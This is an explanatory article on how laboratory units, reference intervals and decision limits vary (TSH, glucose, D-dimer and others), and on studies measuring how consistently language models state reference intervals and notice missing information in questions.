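A mole of glucose weighs about 180 grams, so 1 millimole per litre (mmol/L) is 180 milligrams per litre, or 18 mg/dL. A glucose result of 99 mg/dL is therefore 5.5 mmol/L. A mole of creatinine weighs about 113 grams, so 1 mg/dL is 88.4 micromoles per litre (µmol/L), and a result of 1.2 mg/dL is 106 µmol/L.

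A reader can infer a missing unit from the size of a number if the value would be absurd in the other unit. Someone who writes "my fasting glucose is 99" almost certainly means mg/dL, because 99 mmol/L would be an extreme medical emergency, while a reading of "5.5" must be in mmol/L.

This works when the conversion factor is larger than the ratio between the highest and lowest plausible results. Suppose that plausible results run from *a* to *b* in the unit with the smaller numbers, and that converting to the other unit multiplies them by *k*. Numbers between *ka* and *b* are then plausible in both units. If *ka* is greater than *b*, no such numbers exist. With rough figures for the range of results that hospitals see:

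| Analyte | Units | Factor *k* | Numbers plausible in both units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creatinine | mg/dL and µmol/L | 88.4 | almost none |
| Glucose | mmol/L and mg/dL | 18 | about 18 to 50 |
| C-reactive protein | mg/dL and mg/L | 10 | about 1 to 30 |
| D-dimer | DDU and FEU | about 2 | nearly all |

Only a narrow range of glucose values is plausible in both mg/dL and mmol/L, but confusing the units in that range is dangerous. A glucose of 30 is far too low in mg/dL and is treated with sugar, but in mmol/L it is far too high and is treated with insulin.

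A C-reactive protein result given without its unit is ambiguous, because the same number can be plausible in either mg/L or mg/dL. Forte, D'Alonzo and colleagues (2022), in *Laboratory-Reported Normal Value Ranges Should Not Be Used to Diagnose Periprosthetic Joint Infection*, surveyed 85 American laboratories. Of the 80 that gave details for this test, 59% reported it in mg/L and 41% in mg/dL. A result of "3" could therefore mean 3 mg/L, which most of these laboratories would call normal, or 3 mg/dL (30 mg/L), which all of them would call high.

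D-dimer, the hardest case, is a mixture of fragments left when the body dissolves a blood clot. Doctors use a low result to help rule out a clot in the lungs. Some manufacturers calibrate their assays with purified D-dimer and report D-dimer units (DDU). Others use the breakdown products of a clot made from fibrinogen, a clotting protein, and report fibrinogen-equivalent units (FEU). *D-dimer Testing in Pulmonary Embolism with a Focus on Potential Pitfalls* (Wauthier, Favresse et al., 2022) reports that results in FEU are about twice those in DDU because the FEU reference molecule is heavier (340 kilodaltons, compared with 195).

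Werfen sells D-dimer assays that report in D-dimer units (DDU), with a cut-off of 230 micrograms per litre (µg/L), and others that report in fibrinogen equivalent units (FEU), with a cut-off of 500 µg/L. A result of 400 µg/L could therefore call for a scan if it is in DDU, or help rule out a clot if it is in FEU. The size of the number can indicate whether a result is in mg/L or µg/L, since 0.4 mg/L equals 400 µg/L, but not whether it is in FEU or DDU. Seven mass units are in use, each with either FEU or DDU, so the test can be reported in 14 ways. Forte and colleagues found six of them in their survey.

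Even the laboratory sometimes can't easily find out which kind of unit a D-dimer kit uses, because the instructions for some approved kits don't specify it, according to *National recommendations for blood collection, processing, performance and reporting of results*, from Croatia's society for laboratory medicine. Converting units by doubling DDU values doesn't make two assays equivalent, since their antibodies recognise different fragments. In one survey of 3,800 laboratories, the CV between D-dimer methods was 42%.

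For TSH, the two common units, mIU/L and µIU/mL, give the same number, so the person with a TSH of 4.5 can safely leave the unit out.

### Decision limits

The American Diabetes Association's *Diagnosis and Classification of Diabetes* (2025) gives the decision limits for diabetes, the values at or above which doctors diagnose it, as an HbA1c of 6.5% (48 mmol/mol) or a fasting glucose of 126 mg/dL (7.0 mmol/L) in people who aren't pregnant. Laboratories don't recalculate these limits from their own healthy volunteers, so the same limits can apply in many places.

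Gounden and Moodley (2025), in *What's in a number*, trace the glucose thresholds for diabetes to three fairly small studies of harm, which tested people without diabetic eye disease and followed them for three to eight years to see who developed it. American experts used the results to set criteria in 1979. In 1997 an expert panel lowered the fasting threshold from 7.8 to 7.0 mmol/L, so someone whose fasting glucose stayed at 7.4 mmol/L became diabetic under the new rule.

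Organisations can also disagree about what counts as normal. The American Diabetes Association counts a fasting glucose below 5.6 mmol/L as normal, while WHO's limit is 6.1. A result of 5.8 is therefore prediabetes under the American criteria and normal under WHO's. The correct interpretation depends on whose guideline applies, and a laboratory report may not show that.

A shared threshold is only as reliable as the agreement between assays. NGSP reports that the average errors of HbA1c methods ranged from 0 to 0.31 percentage points in a 2024 survey, and that US rules have allowed laboratories an error of 8% in proficiency tests since January 2025. A laboratory could therefore report anything from 6.0% to 7.0% for a sample with a true value of 6.5% and still pass. The College of American Pathologists, which accredits laboratories, has a stricter limit of 6%. In Westgard QC's *PFLM Response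 to HbA1c bias review* (2026), a group of specialists called a recent problem with biased HbA1c results in Britain's National Health Service a cautionary tale for other tests.

Unless a patient clearly has diabetes, the American Diabetes Association requires two abnormal results for a diagnosis. The second result helps guard against random error, but a second HbA1c test at the same laboratory would repeat any bias. HbA1c can also mislead in pregnancy and in people with anaemia, some inherited forms of haemoglobin, or kidney failure requiring dialysis, so doctors rely on glucose tests instead.

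TSH assays share a treatment threshold of 10 mIU/L even though their results differ. Roche's assay reads on average 40% higher than Abbott's, so a result of 10 on Roche's corresponds to about 7 on Abbott's.

People can confuse decision limits with reference limits in either direction. Surgeons who suspect an infection around an artificial joint may treat the laboratory's upper reference limit as a threshold for infection. Forte and colleagues applied both the laboratory limits from their survey and internationally agreed thresholds to results from patients awaiting repeat joint surgery. Judged by those thresholds, the laboratories' limits wrongly flagged an average of 18% of C-reactive protein results, 42% of D-dimer results and 93% of white blood cell counts in joint fluid. The last figure is so high because the median laboratory limit was 5 cells per microlitre, while the agreed threshold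 is 3,000. The researchers didn't check these results against confirmed infections.

The opposite error is to treat a result inside the reference interval as proof that no action is needed. In *Nationwide Multicenter Reference Interval Study for 28 Common Biochemical Analytes in China*, the upper reference limits for cholesterol, triglycerides (another blood fat) and uric acid were above the decision limits. Many apparently healthy people have cholesterol high enough to raise their risk of disease, yet their results fall inside the reference interval.

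A result below a decision limit can still be above the normal range. An HbA1c of 6.3%, for example, is below the threshold for diabetes, but the American Diabetes Association classes it as prediabetes.

### Harmonisation and common intervals

Harmonisation can mean making assays agree or making laboratories report the same interval. A common interval is hard to justify unless the assays agree. According to Bunch, it requires a reference method, assays traceable to that method, and measurements of healthy people at several centres under a shared protocol.

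In 2012 an IFCC committee launched a worldwide study of reference intervals. According to *Derivation of Russian-specific reference intervals for complete blood count, iron markers and related vitamins*, participating countries received a panel of serum samples with known values so that they could compare their intervals. The study aimed to produce intervals for each country or region, not one set for the world. Friščić and colleagues mention that a separate IFCC task force on a global database of reference intervals also promotes shared protocols and large datasets.

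These and similar efforts have largely standardized HbA1c measurement. Potassium results also agree well between laboratories, as do creatine kinase results on most instruments, according to *Standardization in laboratory medicine*, which covers Spanish surveys from 2015 and 2016. Agreement on creatinine has improved a lot. Insulin results still differ between methods, with a CV of about 16% in the College of American Pathologists' *2026 ABGIC A Accuracy Based Glucose Insulin and C Peptide* (2026).

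The main argument for common intervals is consistency. Two laboratories that get the same number for the same blood have little reason to differ on whether to flag it. Sant-Rayn Pasricha, who led research for WHO's new guideline, told the Australian institute WEHI that a patient could be anaemic at one clinic but not at another. Common intervals also spare laboratories the cost of a full study.

Local reference intervals aren't always based on local data. Timbrell describes a study that tested at least 120 healthy volunteers on two Abbott analysers and found that many of the manufacturer's intervals came from published literature. The volunteers' results differed by more than 10% from the common intervals of the UK's Pathology Harmony group for half the tests on one analyser and a quarter on the other. They differed from the manufacturer's upper limits by more than 10% for 40% and 47% of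 tests. On this evidence, the common intervals were no worse overall than the ones they would replace, although chance would also produce some differences of that size with only 120 people.

Calcium is a favourable case because two British reference intervals for it nearly match. UK Pathology Harmony's interval is 2.20–2.60 mmol/L, and a later study of more than half a million British patients, cited by Alpay and colleagues, found 2.19–2.56 mmol/L. A result of 2.58 would be normal under the first interval and high under the second, but very few other results would be classified differently.

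The case against common intervals is strongest where populations differ. *Establishment and verification of reference intervals for blood cell analysis in extremely high altitude* reports that local haemoglobin intervals from a very high-altitude region of China agreed poorly with the national ones. Many African laboratories, by contrast, use intervals derived from Americans and Europeans. Gounden and Moodley cite a review that found only 80 usable African studies from 20 countries, nearly a third of them from Ethiopia.

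Common intervals seem justified for analytes such as potassium, where assays agree and healthy people differ little. Haemoglobin can have common rules if they account for the patient. For TSH or CA 19-9, a common interval would make reports look consistent while results from different assays still disagreed, and patients would lose their only clue that the assay matters.

The table below sorts analytes by the missing fact that usually matters most. Some could go in more than one group. Ferritin's reference interval, for example, depends on the patient's sex as well as the method.

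| Group | Analyte | Size or source of the variation |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly the same everywhere | HbA1c | Threshold for diabetes 6.5% (48 mmol/mol); average method errors up to about 0.3 points |
| | Fasting glucose | Threshold for diabetes 7.0 mmol/L (126 mg/dL); limit for "normal" 5.6 or 6.1 mmol/L |
| | Potassium | Errors within accepted limits for almost all groups of Spanish laboratories |
| | Calcium | 2.19–2.56 or 2.20–2.60 mmol/L in Britain |
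| Dependent on facts about the patient | Haemoglobin | Cutoffs from 105 to 130 g/L, plus up to 33 for altitude and 6 for smoking |
| | Creatinine | Age, sex and muscle mass |
| | Creatine kinase | Sex and recent exercise |
| Dependent on the laboratory's method | TSH | Roche about 40% higher than Abbott |
| | Ferritin | Beckman and Roche 31–57% apart |
| | Insulin | CV of about 16% between methods |
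| | D-dimer | CV of 42% between methods, and two kinds of unit |
| | CA 19-9 | Abbott about 6.5 times Roche in survey samples, probably less in patients |

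## What language models say when asked for a reference interval

If someone gives a TSH of 4.5 without a reference interval, a language model must supply its own to call the result normal or high. Unless the model looks one up, that interval comes from its training and may differ for another user who asks the same question. Meyer, Schömig and Streichert (2025), in *ChatGPT and reference intervals*, measured how much the intervals vary by sending three OpenAI models the same requests thousands of times.

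### The Cologne experiment

The team, from University Hospital Cologne, used a German list of 121 laboratory measurements, including enzymes, blood cells, antibodies, tumour markers and drug levels. For each measurement, a program asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o for the lower and upper reference values for a 30-year-old who was 170 cm tall and weighed 70 kg. It sent each model the request 100 times for a man and 100 times for a woman, twice a day for five days, for a total of 6,000 requests per measurement and 726,000 overall.

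The prompt specified the analyte and sample type but not the laboratory or assay. It required the reply to "only include the lower and upper reference limit with the unit", separated by semicolons, so a reply about TSH would look like "0.27;4.20;mIU/L".

The team discarded replies in any other form and replies whose lower limit was above the upper one. It also dropped every analyte whose unit was written the same way in fewer than 80% of the replies. That left 246,842 intervals, about a third of the replies, for 47 analytes.

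The median coefficient of variation (CV) was 26.5% for lower limits and 15.8% for upper limits, but CVs differed widely between analytes. The middle half ran from 7% to 129% for lower limits and from 4.5% to 45.3% for upper limits. Newer models were more consistent. For upper limits, GPT-3.5 Turbo's median CV was more than twice GPT-4's and nearly four times GPT-4o's. The patient's sex made no significant difference.

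The figures for lower limits look worse than they are because many of these limits are close to zero, where even small differences between replies produce a large CV. If 70% of replies gave a lower limit of 0 and the other 30% gave 1, the CV would be 153%, though hardly any patient's result would change category. The figures for upper limits better reflect the differences users would notice.

Answers varied most for tests that laboratories have not harmonised. The team sorted the analytes by an international consortium's harmonisation ratings. Analytes with no harmonisation had coefficients of variation three times as high as adequately harmonised ones for lower limits, and more than twice as high for upper limits. Answers about CA 19-9, the tumour marker on which Abbott and Roche differ widely, were among the more variable, while answers about blood pH hardly varied.

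All three models are now old. The results are from 2024, according to the paper's captions, and OpenAI had released GPT-5 by the time the paper came out in December 2025. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the experiment on 2026 models. The improvement from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o suggests that newer models would vary less, but not how much less.

### What the spread does to a TSH of 4.5

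Suppose a model's answers for the upper limit of TSH follow a bell curve with a mean of 4.2, Roche's limit. With a CV of 15.8%, their standard deviation is 0.158 × 4.2, or about 0.66. The table shows the answers users would get at that CV and at the CVs that bound the middle half of the study's results.

| CV of the upper limit | Middle 95% of answers | Answers that make 4.5 normal | Chance that two users get different verdicts |
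|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5% (lower quartile) | 3.8–4.6 | 6% | 11% |
| 15.8% (median) | 2.9–5.5 | 33% | 44% |
| 45.3% (upper quartile) | 0.5–7.9 | 44% | 49% |

At the median CV, a model would tell a third of users that 4.5 is normal and two-thirds that it is high, even if they had all used the same laboratory. Each user sees only one answer, so nothing in the conversation would reveal the disagreement.

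This is only an illustration. Real answers probably cluster on a few familiar numbers, and the median covers 47 analytes and three models together. GPT-4o's answers about TSH may well have varied much less.

### Units and dropped analytes

Meyer and colleagues report that 75 of the 121 analytes (62%) failed the rule about units, and losing that much of the list might matter. This should leave 46 analytes, but they analysed 47, a discrepancy that hardly matters.

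Some of the inconsistencies were harmless, such as switching between "liter" and "litre" or sometimes writing "pictogram" for "picogram". Others changed the meaning. One reply gave the interval for haematocrit as 0.36–0.45%, which is a hundred times too low. The correct interval is 0.36–0.45, or 36–45%.

The models also used facts they should have ignored. For ciclosporin, a drug that suppresses the immune system, one reply took the usual target of 50–200 nanograms per millilitre, multiplied it by the 70 kg body weight given in the prompt and gave a range of 3,500–14,000. The range doesn't depend on weight, but it can depend on the assay, which the prompt left out.

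Some of the requests had no correct answer. A healthy 30-year-old has no ciclosporin in their blood, so the drug has a target range for treatment but no reference interval. Other requests apparently did not specify the type of sample, since replies about ferritin and total protein mention plasma, serum and whole blood together.

Meyer and colleagues think that dropping so many analytes made the models look steadier than they are, because models may be least reliable on the tests whose units they confuse. This is plausible, and a program that treated "liter" and "litre" as the same word could have helped test it by keeping some of these analytes.

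An error in the other direction is also possible. The paper's methods section doesn't explain what happened to the minority of replies that used a different unit when an analyte passed the 80% rule. Suppose that 90% of replies gave the upper limit for creatinine as 1.2 mg/dL and 10% gave it as 106 µmol/L. These limits are equivalent, but if the team had kept both numbers without converting them to the same unit, the CV would be about 270%.

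### The replies that broke the format

About 8% of all replies did not follow the required format. The rate was 18% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 5% for GPT-4 and 1% for GPT-4o.

A few of the replies without an interval were among the best in the study. Asked about angiotensin-converting enzyme, a protein that helps control blood pressure, one model declined to give limits because they depend on the assay and the laboratory, and suggested checking the laboratory's report. That is a good way to handle an underspecified question and close to what Meyer and colleagues recommend, but without an interval the reply couldn't count towards the results. Another reply asked for the patient's diet and medical history before giving limits for total protein, but those details would not have revealed the laboratory's interval.

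The experiment can't show how often these models would otherwise mention the laboratory, because doing so meant breaking the format the prompt required. The drop in format violations from 18% to 1% may mean that GPT-4o mentioned the laboratory less often, or only that it followed instructions better. Many of the rejected replies just put extra words around an ordinary interval.

### Steady answers can be wrong

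A low CV shows that a model gives nearly the same answer each time. If a model always gave 0.4–4.0 for TSH, its CV would be zero, and it would call 4.5 high for every user, including those whose laboratories print Abbott's interval, which includes 4.5.

Developers can make a model's answers more consistent by lowering its temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks each word, but this gives the model no information about the user's laboratory. At zero, the model always picks the most probable word. Meyer and colleagues don't report the temperature they used, but at zero the spread in answers would probably have been much smaller.

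*Evaluation of the Performance of Advanced Large Language Models in Laboratory Medicine* shows that a model can answer consistently and still often be wrong. In early 2025, Jung, Kim and colleagues gave 12 models 320 multiple-choice questions from Korean examinations for trainee laboratory doctors, asking each question three times at a temperature of zero. Google's models chose the same answer all three times for 99.5% of questions, but one of them, Gemini 1.5 Flash, was right only 52.8% of the time. The best model in the study, Gemini 2.0 Pro, scored 80.0%.

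The models did worst on blood transfusion, with an average of 38.8%. The researchers examined the mistakes of the three newest models and attributed more than half of those on transfusion to a poor understanding of the regional context. Transfusion rules differ between countries, so a model can give an answer that would be correct elsewhere.

Measuring the accuracy of a reference interval is harder because someone has to choose which interval is correct. In *Lab-AI*, Wang, Ouyang and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 Turbo 212 questions about 122 tests, specifying the patient's age, sex or other details where these mattered. They accepted an answer if it matched any of several reputable references, but only 91 answers (43%) did. The model got 54% right for tests with a single range and 36% for tests whose range depends on the patient.

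Exact matching is harsh, since an answer can differ slightly from every reference on the list and still match what some laboratory prints. A more lenient standard can accept limits that classify the same result differently. *Explanatory argumentation in natural language for correct and incorrect medical diagnoses* describes a check of model-generated limits that allowed an error of 20%. If the correct upper limit for TSH were 4.2, that rule would accept anything from about 3.4 to 5.0, so a model could pass whether its limit made a result of 4.5 normal or high.

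*LabQAR* is a collection of 550 reference ranges for 363 tests. It uses multiple-choice questions and includes the type of sample and factors such as sex, age and pregnancy. GPT-4o did better on it than four other models, the newest of which was Llama 3.1. A multiple-choice question still needs one correct option, so this kind of test works best where laboratories agree.

### Two explanations for the pattern

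A model's answers might vary most for poorly harmonised tests for two different reasons. In their discussion, Meyer and colleagues suggest that the models were trained on too little good data about these tests, which would mean that a model hasn't learned the interval. In their conclusion, they predict that harmonisation will make the answers more consistent because the training data will contain fewer conflicting examples, which implies that a model has learned several intervals and gives one of them.

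The four manufacturers' intervals for TSH show how much variation the second account could produce. If a model chose one of them at random each time, every answer would be a real interval, but the CV would still be about 26% for the lower limit and 8% for the upper limit. The study's median CVs were 26.5% and 15.8%, respectively. TSH is only one test, so the similarity for lower limits may be a coincidence, but the example shows that a large CV needn't mean the model is making numbers up.

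Naming the assay in the prompt would help separate the two explanations. If the model has learned the real intervals, its answers should settle close to 0.27–4.20 for "TSH on a Roche assay" and close to 0.35–4.94 for Abbott. If it lacks good data, its answers should stay scattered or settle on an interval that neither company uses. Researchers could also check what share of the original answers match an interval that some manufacturer or laboratory prints.

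Another approach is to compare tests whose data are scarce but consistent with tests whose data are plentiful but conflicting. Much has been written about TSH, but its assays disagree. If scarce data were the main cause of varying answers, answers about TSH should be fairly steady. If conflicting data were the main cause, answers about TSH should vary, while answers about a rare but well-standardised test should not. Meyer and colleagues looked at harmonisation without adjusting for how much has been written about each test, so their analysis doesn't show which is the main cause.

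Part of the pattern may also come from the CV itself. The normal pH of arterial blood is about 7.35–7.45. Raising the upper limit by the full width of that interval, 0.1, changes it by only 1.3%, whereas the equivalent increase for Roche's TSH interval changes the upper limit by 94%. A model could therefore make serious errors about pH and still have a tiny CV. Dividing the standard deviation by the width of the interval would give a fairer comparison.

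The second explanation seems more likely for common tests such as TSH, where real intervals conflict and models have plenty of training data. For obscure tests, both explanations may apply.

### Looking the interval up

Wang and colleagues built Lab-AI so that a model wouldn't have to rely on memory. It uses retrieval, meaning it finds relevant text in a database and gives it to the model with the question. The database holds the "Normal Results" sections of articles from MedlinePlus, a health website run by the US National Library of Medicine.

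When a user asks for the normal range of a test, Lab-AI finds the two closest entries and checks whether the range depends on facts about the patient. If it does, the system collects these facts through multiple-choice questions and then gives the matching range. For red blood cells, for example, it would need the patient's sex, because the range is 4.7–6.1 million per microlitre for men and 4.2–5.4 million for women.

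With retrieval, GPT-4 Turbo answered 211 of the 212 questions correctly. Its one error was answering "N/A" for a stain that detects certain bacteria, where the normal result is that none are present. The model also identified 95% of the factors it needed to know, up from 73% without retrieval, and 95% of the factors it named were relevant, up from 69%.

These scores show that the model could copy the right line from a page. The researchers graded its answers against the same MedlinePlus articles that the software had retrieved, so an answer could get full marks and still differ from the range on the user's laboratory report. They tested the two steps separately, using questions about ranges, and did not test whether a patient who typed in a result would get a correct interpretation.

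For 82 of the 122 tests, the researchers found no factor that changed the range, and treated the range as universal. For the other tests, the factors were usually sex (22 tests) or age (16), and occasionally pregnancy, posture or being an athlete. A factor counted only if the article on that test gave separate numbers for it. The article on aldolase, an enzyme, mentions a slight difference between men and women but gives only one range, so Lab-AI was not supposed to ask about sex.

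The factors did not include the laboratory or the assay, so nothing would prompt Lab-AI to ask someone with a TSH of 4.5 where the test was done. Retrieval would replace a varying guess with a consistent range that might still be wrong for that person. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that ranges differ between facilities and methods, and they plan to let patients enter their own laboratory's intervals. This would address the problem more directly than a larger database would.

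### Interpreting whole reports

Patients often want to know what a full set of results means. *Comparison of ChatGPT, Gemini, and Le Chat with physician interpretations* (2024), an earlier study led by Meyer, compared the chatbots' answers to 100 questions about blood counts from an online health forum with those of certified physicians. The physicians did better. Depending on the chatbot, 51% to 64% of its answers were appropriate, and 22% to 33% made the patient's condition seem worse than it was.

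In the later paper, Meyer and colleagues write that patients on the forum often left out their reference intervals, and that this can make chatbots' errors worse. The forum questions can't show how much worse, because people who leave out the interval may also leave out their symptoms or medicines. A better test would give a model the same reports with and without the intervals.

The chatbots consistently added that they were not doctors and that the patient should seek professional advice. Because this disclaimer is the same for every question, someone with a TSH of 4.5 can't learn from it that the answer depends on the reference interval on their own lab report.

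Yu's *Are Large Language Models ready for the lab medicine?* describes a 2024 study with a more favourable result. Evaluators preferred ChatGPT's answers to professionals' for nearly 76% of patients' questions about laboratory results. They found its answers clearer and better structured, though sometimes too long. The two studies measured different things, and a clear, well-organised answer can still be based on the wrong interval.

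Newer models do well when they have the interval. Ye, Qi and colleagues, in *Performance Evaluation of GPT-5, Grok 4, and DeepSeek R1* (2026), gave the three models 100 blood count reports, with reference intervals included, from patients with blood disorders at a Chinese hospital. Each model listed the abnormal results in every report. The four laboratory physicians who reviewed the 300 lists recorded one factual error, a threshold that DeepSeek R1 had misread.

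The models made more mistakes on tasks where the report didn't contain the answer. GPT-5 made 12 errors of fact when explaining the analyser's warning messages, and all three models sometimes drew conclusions about a disease from a single result. They were also sensitive to missing information. When the researchers removed the doctor's initial suspicion from the prompt, the share of cases in which the model's first diagnosis was correct fell:

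| Model | With the doctor's suspicion | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 93% | 79% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 92% | 77% |
| Grok 4 | 89% | 72% |

Some of that fall must come from losing a hint, because the doctor's suspicion was often the correct diagnosis. Grok 4 seems to have relied heavily on it, since its first diagnosis matched the suspicion in 96% of cases. The researchers also chose patients whose blood counts had typical abnormal patterns, so the test largely left out borderline results like a TSH of 4.5. The prompt banned disclaimers, which discouraged the models from explaining what other information they needed.

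A study at Mass General Brigham, a US hospital group, found a similar weakness in models that included GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 3.0 Flash. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*, the models named the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time, but failed more than 80% of the time to produce a suitable list of possible diagnoses, which doctors need to do early in a case, when they have little information.

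General health benchmarks do little to fill these gaps. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026) found laboratory results in only 5.2% of the benchmark questions it examined, and text copied directly from health records, such as a doctor's notes or a pathology report, in 0.6%. A model can therefore score well on these benchmarks without interpreting many laboratory results, let alone results given without a reference interval.

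## How a model can tell that information is missing

To notice that a question is underspecified, a model has to check whether the facts it has allow more than one answer. Researchers have defined this check precisely enough to score models on it, first with puzzles missing one fact and later with puzzles and medical cases missing up to four.

### Sufficient sets

Li and colleagues treat a question as a constraint satisfaction problem, in which the solver works out one value from rules and known facts. Their QuestBench example about Janet, who had some eggs and ate one, has all the parts:

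- The variables are the quantities involved: eggs at the start, eggs eaten and eggs left.
- Each variable has a domain, meaning the values it could take. Here these are whole numbers.
- The constraints are the rules that connect the variables. Eggs left equals eggs at the start minus eggs eaten.
- The known values are the ones the question supplies. Janet ate one egg.
- The target is the variable the user wants to know, which is eggs left.

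A question has an answer if only one value of the target fits the rules and the known values, and it is underspecified if two or more fit. A sufficient set is a set of missing facts that would leave only one possible answer if they were known. In Janet's case, the number of eggs at the start is a sufficient set by itself.

In MT-InfoSeek, the test suite behind *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, Huang and colleagues extended this to questions that lack several facts. A set of missing facts is sufficient if any two combinations of values that are still possible and agree on those facts also agree on the target. They measure how much is missing by *k*, the number of facts in the smallest sufficient set. For Janet, *k* is 1. If the question also left out how many eggs she ate, *k* would be 2.

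The definition depends on the target, so a fact can be missing without mattering, like the manufacturer when the TSH is 12.

*k* is also a worst case. Suppose a player has to identify a swimming animal that could be a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. The player needs three facts to tell all four apart: whether the animal has gills, whether it lays eggs and whether it has feathers. So *k* is 3, but if the animal is a shark, asking about gills is enough.

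### One question in place of several

Someone who asks about a TSH of 4.5 may have left out the units, the assay, their age and whether they are pregnant. It is better for a model to ask for the reference interval on the user's own report than to ask about each of these. The laboratory has already chosen that interval for its assay, and sometimes for the patient's age and sex. If the model asked for the missing details instead, it would have to recall the matching interval, and models often recall intervals inconsistently.

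If the user only wants to know whether the laboratory counts 4.5 as normal, the printed upper limit is a sufficient set by itself and *k* is 1.

| Missing fact | Can the printed interval replace it? |
|---|---|
| Assay | Yes, if the laboratory prints the right interval for its assay |
| Units | Yes, because the result and the interval share them |
| Age and sex | Only if the laboratory prints separate intervals for different groups |
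| Pregnancy | Often not |

Units hardly matter for TSH, but for other tests the printed reference interval can make up for not knowing the unit. A patient with a D-dimer result of 400 µg/L may not know whether it is in DDU or FEU, but they don't need to know if the report shows "below 500" next to the result.

The argument fails in some cases, most clearly in pregnancy. TSH usually falls in early pregnancy, and a general laboratory may have left pregnant women out when it set its interval, so a result inside the printed interval could be high for a pregnant patient. To judge whether 4.5 is normal for this user, the model may need to know both the interval and whether the user is pregnant, so *k* is 2. It can still ask about the interval first. If the printed upper limit is 4.2, the result is high whether or not the user is pregnant, and the second question is unnecessary.

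The user may also have no report, or only a phone message that reads "TSH 4.5". The model could ask which laboratory ran the test, but it would then need to find that laboratory's reference interval. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they built every problem in their suite to have a sufficient set, and that in practice some gaps can't be filled with any available evidence.

Finally, if the user really wants to know about treatment, the target is different and the printed interval doesn't settle it.

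### Finding one missing fact

QuestBench tests whether models can find a sufficient set when *k* is 1. The model gets a problem and a list of possible questions, and has to choose one that would settle the answer. The logic problems give rules about an imaginary person called Alice, such as that she is stubborn if she is jittery and strange, and the model has to choose which of her other traits to ask about. In the planning problems, the model has to find the shortest way to rearrange some blocks when the problem only partly describes how they are stacked at the start. Some of these need no question, because the same plan works whatever the missing detail is.

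The best models chose a correct question in 40–50% of logic and planning problems. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 49.9% on logic and 42.3% on planning, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored 47.3% on planning. With the same plain prompt, GPT-4o scored 27.4% on logic and 24.5% on planning. On school maths problems like Janet's, the best scores were 94% for word problems and 99% for the same kind of problem written as equations.

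Much of the difference probably comes from problem size. The maths problems have three or four variables on average, whereas the logic problems offer about 38 possible questions and the planning problems about 46. The larger problems are still solvable, since a simple search program that worked backwards from the target for up to ten steps got 99.8% on logic and 93.9% on planning.

Models that could solve a complete problem couldn't always tell what was missing from an incomplete version. Li and colleagues restored the missing fact, kept only the problems that a model could then solve, and recalculated how often it had chosen the right question when the fact was missing. Scores barely changed on logic problems and rose on planning problems, where the best was still only 54%.

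The researchers also mixed complete problems with incomplete ones and told the models to answer "not sure" when a fact was missing. That was the right reply for 41.8% of the planning problems, but Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking gave it for only 1.4% of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 4.6% and GPT-4o for 0.7%. Models that were better at detecting that a fact was missing were only slightly better at identifying it, with a correlation of about 0.1 for logic and planning and just under 0.3 for maths.

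These results date from June 2024 to March 2025, so the models are old. MT-InfoSeek tested newer models on similar logic problems. When they were told that exactly one fact was missing, GPT-5 identified it 58.5% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 78%. The conditions differ too much for a direct comparison with QuestBench, but the task wasn't trivial for either model.

The logic puzzles are easier than the TSH question in one respect, because they state every rule and list every variable, and the model only has to work out which variable matters. The TSH question doesn't mention assays, so a model has to know that assays differ before it can consider asking which one was used. But the TSH question involves few variables and few steps of reasoning, which makes it more like the school maths problems. A poor score on the logic puzzles is therefore weak evidence that a model would overlook the assay.

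### Underestimating the gap and stopping too soon

MT-InfoSeek has 5,251 problems covering logic, maths, gene regulation, medicine and the game of 20 Questions. Over half are school maths problems that the stronger models almost always solve, so the logic and gene problems are more informative.

Huang and colleagues' suite measures whether a model gathered enough information separately from whether it answered correctly, because a model can often guess. On an older collection of medical cases, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model from Alibaba was right 58% to 69% of the time with only part of the patient's information, compared with 86% to 91% with all of it. The suite tests each problem with different hidden answers, so a model can't succeed by always giving the most likely one. It also records whether the facts the model collected would settle the answer.

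In the first test, models estimated how many facts a logic problem lacked, choosing a number from zero to four or "not sure". They chose zero for only 0.6% of problems. But GPT-5's accuracy fell from 93.5% with one missing fact to 50% with two and 25.5% with three, and other models showed the same decline. When two facts were missing, models guessed too low more than four times as often as too high.

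Every problem in this test was missing information, so a model that always reported a gap would have done just as well. The 0.6% therefore doesn't show whether models can tell incomplete problems from complete ones. QuestBench's mixed test is better evidence on that point, though it used older models.

Models also had trouble choosing which facts to ask for. No model named the exact set in more than 40% of logic problems that lacked two facts, or 20% of those that lacked three. Knowing *k* helped only a little. Most of these problems had several equally small sets of facts that would have been enough, and the researchers barred questions about the alternatives so that each model had to find the same set. A model helping a real patient can ask for whichever set the patient can supply most easily.

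In the main test, models asked one question at a time and decided when to answer. The table shows how often they gathered enough facts to solve a logic problem.

| Model | One fact missing | Two missing | Three missing | Average questions when three are missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 97.5% | 95.5% | 4.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 98.3% | 90.8% | 85.8% | 5.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.5% | 60.3% | 40.5% | 2.8 |
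| Qwen3-30B | 71.0% | 49.0% | 27.5% | 3.7 |

Gemini 3 Flash often stopped asking questions too soon. With three facts missing, it had enough information when it answered in only 40.5% of cases, but its answer was right in 67.5%. Every answer is either true or false, so guessing at random in the remaining cases would have brought its accuracy to about 70%. Judged by its final answers alone, the model would have seemed much better at asking questions than it was.

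GPT-5 rarely stopped asking questions too soon, but in 81.5% of the problems that lacked three facts, it kept asking after it had enough information. This would waste a real user's time.

The ranking also depends on the subject. In problems about networks of genes that switch one another on and off, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gathered enough facts about 90% of the time when four were missing, while GPT-5 did so 63% of the time on one version of the task and 52% on the other. On logic problems that lacked three facts, Gemini 3.1 Pro gathered enough only 38% of the time. Models stop too soon on average, but this isn't true of every model or every task.

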